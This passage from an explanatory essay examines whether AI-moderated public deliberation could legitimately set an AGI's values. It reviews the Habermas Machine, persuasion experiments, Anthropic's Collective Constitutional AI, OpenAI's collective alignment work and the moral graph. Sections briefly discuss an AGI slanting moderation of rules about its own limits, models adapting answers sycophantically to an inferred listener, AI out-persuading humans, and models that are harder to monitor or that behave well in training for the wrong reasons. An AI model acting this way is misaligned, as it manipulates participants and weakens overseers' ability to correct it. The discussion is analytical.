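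The 68% matches the questionnaire people filled in after each process. By the same calculation, delegates recovered less of the gap on the study's other measures of satisfaction: about 58% when people compared all three processes at the end, and about 40% in ratings people gave during each process.

Everyone else in the "direct" discussion was an AI agent, so these results do not show that sending a delegate comes close to a discussion among people. One participant found it hard to keep up with the bots. When the researchers asked people to imagine a discussion with other humans, they split about evenly between preferring that and preferring a delegate. People changed their own budgets slightly more after direct discussion (15.4 points) than after sending a delegate (13.9), which suggests that people who send a delegate miss some of the deliberation.

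Participants could also feel fairly treated without having equal influence. A participant could see whether her delegate described her views correctly, but not whether a longer message would have won her another three points. Still, one participant felt that the delegate had been "steamrolled", and 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

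Researchers have proposed a remedy for most of these problems, but they have tested only some of them:

| Problem | Proposed remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups don't take part | Targeted recruitment, plain language and several languages | The Habermas Machine worked with a representative sample, but subgroups need separate tests |
| The model predicts some people badly | Remove details that mislead it | Helped with gender and education but backfired with race |
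| | Tell it to be fair, or ask it several times | Did not reliably help, and the instruction sometimes made errors worse |
| | Show people its predictions and let them correct them, or ask them clarifying questions | Proposed by Tessler and colleagues but untested |
| Drafts leave out minorities | A proportional slate | Worked well in one trial on abortion |
| People exaggerate | Rankings instead of scores | Limits exaggeration in votes but not in written opinions |
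| Hidden instructions or bias distort a slate | Let participants vote on one another's statements too, and reject a slate that ignores a large enough group | Proposed by Fish and colleagues but untested |
| Delegates sound alike | Interview people on each topic | Opinions were more varied, but the sample was small |
| Delegates misrepresent people | Let users correct them, with a weekly reminder | Fewer than one user in ten had revised an opinion |
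| Wordy or late delegates gain influence | A limited number of messages, which delegates can use when they like | Proposed by Anthis and colleagues but untested |

Tessler and colleagues also suggest accounting for the model's uncertainty. If the model estimates a 60% chance that a member prefers the delay, it could count 0.6 of a vote for the delay instead of a whole one. Qi and colleagues tried something similar with their predicted elections, and it changed the error for any group by at most 1.5 points. The models were usually consistent even when they were wrong, so there was little uncertainty to account for.

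Limiting the number of messages may not equalize influence either. In the experiments by Anthis and colleagues, every delegate sent one message per round, but those with longer messages still had more influence. A word limit would address length more directly, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of a better model.

Letting people correct the model is probably the most attractive of the untested remedies, because they know their own views best. But it would favor people with the time to check and the confidence to object. Those whose writing the model misreads may also have the most trouble explaining in writing what it got wrong.

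## Can an AGI be neutral about the values that will govern it?

Even if every participant had the same influence, the moderator would have some influence of its own. When the subject is an AGI's values and the AGI is the moderator, critics can object that the proposal is circular:

1. A moderator has to judge which contributions are relevant, which are disrespectful and which claims are well supported.
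2. These judgments depend on values.
3. The deliberation is meant to supply the AGI's values.
4. So the AGI already needs values of the kind that the deliberation is meant to supply.

Suppose a participant says that a heart patient who stops taking his pills is committing suicide, and that suicide is a sin. If the moderator treats the remark as relevant, it accepts a religious reason for a rule that will also bind people with no religion. If it treats the remark as irrelevant, it excludes some participants' main reason. It must also decide whether the remark insults a woman whose brother died this way. A more intelligent moderator would still have to make these choices, because letting the remark pass is also a choice.

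Human moderators can be biased too, and people still hold citizens' assemblies. But America in One Room, held in Dallas, needed about 40 moderators, whose biases probably differed and partly cancelled out. A single AGI could moderate every table and make the same mistake at all of them. It would also be moderating a discussion of the values that will govern it, whereas the participants in Dallas weren't writing rules for their moderators.

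### Rules that nearly everyone accepts

One reply is that a moderator needs only a few procedural values, which people dispute much less than the question they are deliberating. People who disagree about whether an AGI should ever override a patient can still all want equal time, honest summaries and a secret vote. Li and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for their self-reflection chatbot, which must not argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise a person's position, imply that one position is more enlightened, or try to make anyone less extreme. People on both sides of the Medicaid debate could probably accept these rules.

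This reply removes much of the circularity, since an AGI could follow such rules before anyone had decided what it should do about the prescriptions. It fails when the disagreement about the answer extends to the procedure. Some people think that a man in despair isn't really choosing for himself when he cancels his prescription. They have the same reason to doubt his vote in the deliberation, so a moderator that counts it like any other is siding with their opponents.

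Even the instruction to "be unbiased" is open to dispute. Palomo Hernández points out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that bias has no agreed definition. In a narrow sense, a system is biased if its predictions are inaccurate, and in a broader sense, if it has socially undesirable tendencies. Suppose 80 of 100 participants are prejudiced against people with mental illness. A moderator that reports their opinions accurately is unbiased in the narrow sense but may be biased in the broader one. So participants who all ask for an unbiased moderator could want it to do opposite things.

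### Three meanings of neutrality

People who ask for a neutral moderator may have any of three things in mind:

- No stake: the moderator neither gains nor loses from the result.
- Equal treatment: it applies the same standards to every view.
- No effect: the group reaches the result it would have reached without the moderator.

An AI mediator that drafts statements cannot meet the "no effect" standard. It has to choose among many accurate ways of stating a position, and some will win more support than others. For example, "The AGI may delay a patient's order by up to a day" and "The AGI must carry out a patient's order within a day" can describe the same rule. The first wording emphasizes the AGI's power and the second emphasizes its limits, so people who fear interference will probably prefer the second. Choosing at random wouldn't help, because the wording could still change the result.

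The mediator can also decide the result by choosing which options people compare. Take the earlier circle of majority preferences, in which "never override" beats "delay", "delay" beats "always override", and "always" beats "never". Suppose the mediator puts two rules to a vote and then puts the winner against the remaining rule:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
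| Never or delay | Never | Never or always | Always |
| Delay or always | Delay | Delay or never | Never |
| Always or never | Always | Always or delay | Delay |

Even though everyone votes honestly and the mediator says nothing false, the mediator can get any of the three results by choosing which pair is voted on first. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. The Habermas Machine limits it by having members rank several statements at once, although its last step is a choice between two.

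Whoever writes the question has even more control. In the DeepMind experiments, a language model generated the candidate questions from a few examples, and the designers then screened them. Palomo Hernández objects that this put the AI system in charge of the political agenda. That matters little in an experiment that changes no laws, but an AGI that asked a real assembly "How long may an AGI delay a patient's order?" would be presupposing that some delay is acceptable.

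*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends a more limited role for AI. It distinguishes systems that find consensus among positions people have written from systems that generate a consensus statement, and warns that the second kind may replace human deliberation. If the AI used only participants' own statements, it would no longer control the wording, but it would still choose which statements each person sees. It also couldn't propose compromises that no participant had thought of, which is a main reason for wanting an AGI moderator.

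It makes more sense to test whether a moderator treats opposing views equally than whether it has no effect, since there would be no point in using a moderator that had none. Researchers could give it 60 opinions in favour of "never" and 40 in favour of "always", then a matching set with the numbers reversed. If it wrote a firm statement for the majority in the first case and a hesitant one in the second, it would be favouring "never".

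### An AGI with a stake in the result

An AGI that moderated a discussion about its own limits would probably have a stake in the outcome. Rules about who may inspect it, when people may shut it down, and what it must never do could make its existing goals harder to achieve. This could bias its moderation even if it were neither selfish nor conscious. If developers had trained it to protect patients' health, for example, it might treat a ban on overriding patients' decisions as an obstacle and write weaker drafts of the ban. This is conjecture about a system that may never exist, but organisers would need evidence against it before they let an AGI moderate.

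An AGI could let a person or another AI system moderate questions about its own limits, just as a judge is expected to step aside from a case in which they have a personal interest. But if the deliberation covers all of the AGI's values, nearly every question affects what it may do, so it would have little left to moderate.

Companies can have a conflict of interest too. Suppose a company's AI mediator runs a discussion about whether outsiders should audit that company's products. A statement that calls for "appropriate oversight" could win wide support without committing the company to anything. Palomo Hernández raises a similar concern about Google's Habermas Machine. He argues that it presents AI as good for society, which could make people see less risk in AI and demand less regulation. Google's interest in that outcome is a reason to examine the machine closely, but it doesn't show that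 the designers slanted it.

### Starting with a weaker moderator

People could avoid part of the conflict of interest by starting with a system that is not an AGI. They would use a simple tool to agree on rules for a better moderator, use that moderator to revise the rules, and repeat the process. Countries sometimes do something similar when they elect a first parliament under flawed rules and let it amend those rules. A simple tool is also easier to check, so people could catch mistakes early.

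This reply depends on each round making the moderator fairer. If each round halves the bias, about 3% of it is left after five rounds, but if each round increases the bias by 10%, it is about 61% larger by then.

A moderator's bias could grow by driving people away. Suppose the first moderator gives religious reasons slightly less weight than other reasons. Some religious participants leave in frustration, and the remaining participants approve rules for the next moderator that give religious reasons even less weight. Approval could rise in every round because the people who objected have left. To notice this, organisers would need a measure of bias that doesn't depend on the moderator or the remaining participants, such as interviews with people who left.

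### Would several AI systems correct one another?

Organisers could also use AI moderators from several companies and have each one check the others' drafts. Suppose each of three systems overlooks a certain kind of unfairness one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it one time in 125. But using three is no better than using one if they always make the same mistakes.

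Some evidence suggests that current models lean in similar directions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' votes on parliamentary motions with those of real parties. The models were left-leaning or centrist and were biased against right-wing conservative parties. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-play and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while xAI's Grok averaged −7.8, which was not reliably different from zero.

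Models from different companies can also share cultural leanings. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three models personal dilemmas from ten countries and compared their advice with answers from those countries to the World Values Survey. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the survey answers, especially for Nigeria, and the bias was almost equally large in Claude and GPT-5.4. The exception was Japan, where the models relied on traditional stereotypes and gave advice less individualist than Japanese people's answers.

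These leanings are hard to measure, however. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested eight of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models in 14 languages. Most leaned toward the libertarian left on average, but the results depended heavily on the language, the instructions and the format of the answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that American, European and Chinese models all fell in the self-expression half of a map of cultural values. The paper attributes this mainly to the test, which has only ten questions, all in English, so the result may not reflect a bias the models share.

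A model's apparent politics also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the person asking, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to 14–43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. The models usually guessed that an unidentified questioner was a researcher or academic, and in 75% of cases in a follow-up test, they picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted.

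This shouldn't reassure anyone who wants an AI moderator. A model that adapts to each listener does not treat views equally. A mediator reads the opinions of several people who disagree, and none of these studies tested whose views the model would adapt to in that situation. If models from different companies all write as if their reader were the same academic, they could overlook the same complaints.

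A panel of AI moderators would still be useful for finding disputed passages, especially if its models had different leanings. But when its members disagree about whether a draft is fair, somebody has to decide who is right. A larger panel might also make people less careful. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they thought was an AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group. Those agents were group members, so the effect might not carry over to moderators.

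### Could people overrule a persuasive moderator?

The most direct reply to the circularity objection is that if people can inspect and reject every draft, the moderator's values cannot take effect without their approval. This reply fails if the moderator can change what people approve of.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive current models are in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

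The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and had three weeks to prepare. All 56 had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
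|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI also increased donations. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

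The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

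Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a deliberation about an AGI might end with a vote on the same day, when the effect is strongest.

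The researchers told the AI to persuade in these experiments, so the results show what a moderator could do if it had a stake in the outcome or a faulty instruction, not what an honest one would do. A mediator that writes a single short statement also has less opportunity to persuade than a chatbot that sends several long replies. The greater danger is private coaching before the discussion, which Tessler and colleagues suggest to help people learn about the issue and express their views. They warn that the rapport this builds adds to the risk of manipulation. Organisers could limit the length of the coach's messages, but even an AI with this limit was as persuasive as champion debaters.

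Tessler and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in the Habermas Machine. For each group in their representative sample, they counted how many of the machine's statements favoured a position more than the group's middle opinion did. They checked whether groups that saw more of these statements moved further toward the position. They found no statistically reliable link (p = 0.152), and concluded that bias in the AI had not caused the shifts in opinion.

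This conclusion is too strong. The estimated link was in the direction bias would produce, and the data are compatible with no link or with one about twice as strong as the estimate. The method compares groups, so it could miss a slant in framing that affected them all equally. Of the five positions that gained support, four (fewer prisoners, easier asylum, a higher minimum wage and net zero) are more common on the left, and many later models also lean left. The discussions themselves could just as well have caused these shifts, and support for encouraging national pride also grew. The result is mildly reassuring about one small system but doesn't show that a more persuasive moderator would be safe.

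Participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is weak evidence that the AI didn't influence them, since people who don't notice the influence won't report it.

### Checking a summary of 1,000 opinions

People need to know what is wrong with a draft before they can overrule it. Suppose a mediator reports that most of 1,000 participants would accept a one-day delay. Checking this by reading every opinion, at one minute each, would take almost 17 hours. A random sample of 100 opinions would estimate support to within about ten percentage points, but it would be much less useful for finding omissions. If ten people had raised an objection that the summary left out, the sample would include none of them about 35% of the time.

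Tessler and colleagues describe this as a case of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. They suggest having an AI system write critiques of the summary. For example, it might point out that the summary reports no objections to the delay although participants 214 and 880 both objected, and a person could check those two opinions in a couple of minutes. In a 2022 experiment they cite, such critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. Tessler and colleagues also propose having other AI systems criticise or debate these critiques, which early evidence suggests may work better than a single critique.

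The other aid is task decomposition, which divides the work into pieces small enough for a person to check. Combining opinions table by table is one example. Organisers could also have one AI system list everyone who mentions despair and a second system list everyone who mentions religion, then ask people to check part of each list.

Both aids make errors easier to find, but neither fully answers the circularity objection. A critic that shares the mediator's leanings may not rate a missing religious argument as worth reporting. Task decomposition requires someone to choose the categories, and an objection that fits none of them could be left out even if every list is correct. Participants can help by checking the summary for their own argument and reporting any omission, since each has only one opinion to check.

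Supervisors might also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to see why it left something out. This may become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

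## Has public deliberation already shaped an AI model's values?

Members of the public have supplied the principles for one experimental model and prompted a few changes to the rules for commercial ones. They mostly voted on statements or ranked answers without discussing them with one another, and the companies decided what to do with the results.

### Who writes the rules now

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document that sets out how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values the company intends for its Claude models. It lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges Anthropic's staff and external reviewers. Enterprise AI World reports that Anthropic also asked outside experts for feedback while writing it.

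Anthropic says that Claude helps create its own training data by using the constitution to write practice conversations, produce answers that fit the document's values, and rank possible answers. The 2023 constitution was a list of short principles. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new one gives reasons because Anthropic thinks a model needs to understand why people want it to behave in certain ways.

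Anthropic can also change the constitution. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early to make amendments difficult, since circumstances will change and public debate has barely begun. Keeping amendments easy is sensible for an early draft, but it means Anthropic could easily remove any principle the public managed to add.

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which the company first published in 2024 and has revised several times, including on August 18, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users can change defaults such as tone, but nobody using a model can override the top rules, such as the ban on helping to build a bomb.

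According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The public can send feedback, and OpenAI reports that it has made many changes in response.

OpenAI also argues for keeping a written document as models improve. It says that greater intelligence can't determine which trade-offs to make between values, and that a model whose only rule was "be helpful and safe" would make all those decisions itself. This supports the view that people will still have to choose an AGI's values, however capable it is.

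### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that developers had an "outsized role" in choosing their models' values, since its own staff had written the constitution. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to find out what the public would write instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

The participants were 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had often submitted unusable statements in the pilots. The process had six steps:

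1. The researchers wrote 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution.
2. Participants voted on statements on a version of Polis, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.
4. They scored these by Polis's method, which rewards support in every opinion group. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
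5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. This produced a public constitution of 75 principles.
6. They trained one model on the public constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's 58 principles, which they called the standard constitution.

The last step used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. A model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Further training rewards answers like those it picked.

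To be included, a statement had to pass a stricter test than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Polis had sorted participants into two groups, and each statement's score was the two groups' rates of agreement multiplied together. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement needed the support of at least 72% of each group. This kept either group from being outvoted by the other, but it did not give the same protection to a minority within a group.

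The strict test also removed the hardest questions. Participants voted on whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, and on whether it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support in both groups, so the constitution takes no position on either. Huang and colleagues emphasise how little polarisation they found. The median statement scored 0.25 on their index, where 0 means everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split. But they note that people may agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it.

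This could easily happen in the heart patient's case. One of the 75 principles is to choose the answer that most respects human autonomy, which favours cancelling the man's prescriptions. Another is to choose the answer least likely to let a person come to harm through inaction, which favours refusing. Huang and colleagues didn't ask participants how to weigh such principles against each other, and left the trade-offs to the model. Participants could therefore approve both principles without deciding what an AI should do for him.

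### What changed in the model

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of social stereotypes, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The models differed only in their constitutions, so the public constitution probably reduced the bias, although the experiment can't show which of its principles were responsible.

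The public model was based on input from a representative sample, but its answers to political survey questions were slightly less like Americans' own answers. The difference was two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal, and Huang and colleagues think the model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants may have wanted this, since they had asked for impartiality, and people can hold strong political opinions without wanting a chatbot to share them.

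The public model was more willing to answer questions of fact. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows the landing was real, while the standard model replied that it had no view on controversial claims.

When Anthropic released its commercial model Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. The public had supplied the idea, but Anthropic chose it from among the 75 principles.

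### Following one principle

A principle can change its meaning at each step between the vote and the model's behaviour. The published records make it possible to follow one about uncertain information:

| Stage | Wording or result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity" | The researchers wrote this as an example, and participants voted on it |
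| Training principle | Choose the answer "least likely to provide information without high confidence" | A ban became a comparison between two answers |
| Model's reply when asked if it agrees | Accuracy is a high priority, but withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency | The reply accepts the aim and argues against the rule |

The first change matters because comparing two answers always makes one of them the preferred answer. If a model drafts two answers about a heart drug and both are guesses, the original statement would rule out both, but the training principle still rewards the less doubtful one. Constitutional AI needs principles written as comparisons, so better editing would not have solved the problem completely.

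Huang and colleagues count the model's reply as agreement with the principle. The reply opens with "I agree", whereas the standard model's reply was that it had no principles in that sense. But the next sentence of the first reply is an objection to withholding uncertain information, which is the purpose of the principle. The question also tested only the model's stated view of the principle. To test whether the model followed it, the researchers would have had to ask questions the model lacked the information to answer.

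Another principle favours the answer that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to learn continuously and became smarter with more data. The standard model replied, more accurately, that its knowledge was fixed by its training. The participants presumably wanted an AI that learns from its mistakes, but the principle rewarded the model for saying that it did. This may have made the model less honest, although honesty was among the public's most frequent demands.

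A principle's wording can also make it apply more broadly than its supporters intended. One principle in the public constitution is to choose the answer that is "least scary", and the public model refused a request for a very scary story about death. Some of the people who wanted AI not to be scary may have been thinking of machines that threaten people, and might not have objected to a scary story.

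The researchers chose these single replies to illustrate differences between the models, so the replies don't show how often meaning is lost. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow a specific principle. *SpecEval* (2025) later compared 16 models with their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-4.1, scored 79%. Both models are now old, but OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its production models still did not fully reflect the Model Spec.

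### OpenAI asks about particular answers

OpenAI began funding experiments in "democratic inputs to AI" in May 2023. It awarded ten grants of $100,000 each. In January 2024 it announced a Collective Alignment team to bring public opinion into the design of its models, according to Silicon Republic.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the team's first attempt to bring public views into the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed five to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where people's values differ. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. Having people judge examples instead of the Model Spec itself avoids some of the vagueness of Anthropic's principles.

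OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. OpenAI points out that it had already trained the model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training, so the result is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems.

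The team used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model suggested changes and tested whether they would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and used their own judgment. The researcher was slower but noticed more. In one conversation, they inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. An AGI that handled the heart patient's order would need to recognise the same kind of sign.

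OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt. They did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. A summary by the AI news site LLMBase, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), lists three results:

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted, as a clarification of the existing rule |
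| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed for more research and product work |

The September 2025 Model Spec included several improvements based on this work. The change LLMBase names clarified a rule, while the two bigger requests were delayed or failed.

There was good reason for caution, because participants judged each answer separately. OpenAI notes that they could approve of erotica without considering children's safety. Likewise, someone who reads one tailored political message can't tell how a million of them would affect an election. Experts could have explained these risks to participants and then asked them again, which is a practical reason to prefer deliberation to ratings.

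OpenAI's next decisions had little to do with the participants. In October 2025, the company announced that it would allow erotica after all. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, 2025). By March 2026 the company was retreating from the plan. *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (Axios, 2026) attributes this to technical problems in testing and a shift toward business customers.

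### When the criteria conflict

OpenAI's researchers have since published the criteria that participants wrote and rated. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues describe two versions of the collection, which covers 986 requests. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria, including those that contradict one another. For the core version, an AI model and human reviewers selected at most four criteria per request that were highly rated and compatible with one another.

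One request came from an imaginary manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. On average, participants wanted the model both to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral tone without scolding him. The core version tells the model to warn the manager about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the advantages of women leaders, and not encourage job advertisements aimed at men. These instructions are reasonable, but they omit both of those criteria, and with them the disagreement about whether a chatbot should judge its user. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

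Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, who ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore predicted the group's preferences better than an individual's, as expected when people disagree. The researchers stress that the criteria express participants' views and not OpenAI's, so the company has not promised to follow them.

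### The moral graph

An OpenAI-funded project came closer to AI-moderated deliberation. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute tried to find the values behind people's opinions and then let people compare those values. They tested the method with 500 Americans on three divisive requests to a chatbot, including one for advice about an abortion.

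A participant first said how the chatbot should respond. An AI interviewer then asked what the participant would pay attention to when making a good choice in that situation. It summarised the answers as a short description of a value, which the participant could correct. In the prescription case, a man who began with "do what the patient says" might say he would look for signs that the patient had thought the decision through. A woman who began with "keep him alive" might look for signs of despair. These two values are easier to combine than the opinions they came from.

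Participants then compared values that other people had described. They read a short story, written by a language model, about someone who had switched from acting on one value to acting on another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If enough participants thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The arrows form the moral graph, and a model would follow the values they point to in the situation it faces.

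Among participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. This is a high level of agreement on the process and its result for a subject as divisive as abortion. The figures don't measure agreement on the advice itself, and participants could approve of the graph without foreseeing every answer a model would base on it.

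The method could also fail on the most divisive questions. If people who put the patient's freedom first think concern for his despair is a step backwards, and their opponents think it is an improvement, there may be too little agreement to draw an arrow. The AI had considerable influence too, because it worded the values and wrote the stories that participants used to compare them. A sympathetic story about a doctor who learned to respect a patient's wishes might win votes that a plainer description would not.

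The paper covers how to collect and combine values, but leaves training a model to later work. So the project in which AI did the most to help people reflect had no effect on a model's behaviour.

### Was any of this deliberation?

Participants in all four projects gave their views separately:

| Project | What participants did | What AI did before any training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Wrote statements and voted | Nothing beyond the statistical sorting of votes | An experimental model, and one principle for Claude 3 |
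| Collective alignment | Ranked answers and gave reasons | Compared rankings with the Model Spec and proposed changes | Clarifications to the Model Spec |
| CoVal | Rated and wrote criteria | Cleaned, merged and selected criteria | A public collection of criteria |
| Moral graph | Answered an interviewer and compared values | Interviewed people and wrote up values and stories | A graph that could guide later training |

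Anthropic called its experiment an "online deliberation process", but participants could not reply to one another. Huang and colleagues list discussion between participants as one improvement they would make. Participants in the moral graph process had to explain what lay behind their opinions and consider other people's values, but they could not ask one another about values they disagreed with. The AI delegates that Anthis and colleagues tested in 2026 did exchange arguments about AI safety, but they were dividing imaginary budgets.

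There is good evidence that public votes can change how a model answers without making it less capable. The projects provide no such evidence for a consensus reached through discussion, though nothing in the training method would prevent developers from using one. A citizens' assembly could write 75 principles as easily as 1,002 separate voters could, and developers could train a model on them in the same way.

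None of these projects gave participants the final decision over a commercial model. Anthropic told participants that it would use the rules to instruct its chatbot directly, and it did train a model on them, but only as an experiment. OpenAI warned that the higher a rule stood in the Model Spec, the less likely it would be to adopt a public proposal about it. The public therefore had the least influence over the top rules, which would matter most for an AGI because they limit what any user can make a model do.

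### From answers to actions

The people who voted on Anthropic's constitution were choosing rules for a chatbot that could only write. The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. Whether to report illegal activity would be one of the most important questions for an AGI. A system that manages prescriptions could call the heart patient's doctor, his sister or the police, and people would have to decide when it may do so without asking him. The public constitution leaves this question out for a technical reason that would not apply to such a system.

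Written rules can cover an AI's actions as well as its answers. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for AI agents to the Model Spec. An agent should act only within limits its user has agreed to, and should prefer actions people can reverse. The second principle could support a short delay before an AGI cancels a heart drug, but the first could forbid that delay. OpenAI connects these principles with the release of its ChatGPT Agent and related research. It lists the changes based on public input separately.

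It is harder to know whether a system will follow such rules in situations its training did not cover. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. For example, a model might learn to write respectfully about patients' choices because those answers scored well, but still override a patient once it controlled his prescriptions. The experiments with chatbots can't rule this out because they measured only text.

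Developers could test for this by giving a system control of simulated prescriptions and showing participants what it did. Participants who objected could say whether the rule was wrong or the system had misapplied it. CoVal did a small version of this check when 685 of its original participants returned to rank new answers, including some that an AI had rewritten to fit the group's criteria. They were still judging a chatbot's answers, though, and people judging an AGI's actions would also need to know what happened to the patient afterwards.

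## Would the outcome be democratically legitimate?

The developers in these projects kept the final decision for themselves. Suppose a company instead gives that decision to 10,000 people in a discussion moderated by its AGI. They agree that the system may delay a heart patient's order by a day, and nearly all of them say the process was fair. The company then applies the rule to a billion users. A patient who has never heard of the 10,000 can question their right to make him wait.

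High fairness ratings, like those in the moral graph project and the trials of AI delegates, show how participants felt about the process. They don't establish legitimacy, which depends on whether the people who must live under a decision have reason to accept it, and most of those people never took part. People can also have reason to accept a decision they dislike. Irish voters who wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment disliked the result of the referendum, but they had reason to accept it because they had been free to campaign and vote against the change.

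Giving him access to the AGI doesn't answer him either. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four things people mean by the phrase: letting everyone use AI, letting everyone help develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing control over how society governs it. A free AGI on every phone would let everyone use it without giving them a say in how it is governed. The paper treats governance as the basic meaning, because a public that had control might choose to restrict access. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* likewise says that wide access only partly realises democracy, which also needs a fair, free and equal way to decide matters of public concern.

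### Five conditions and two moderators

Democratic theorists disagree about what makes a decision legitimate, but five conditions come up repeatedly:

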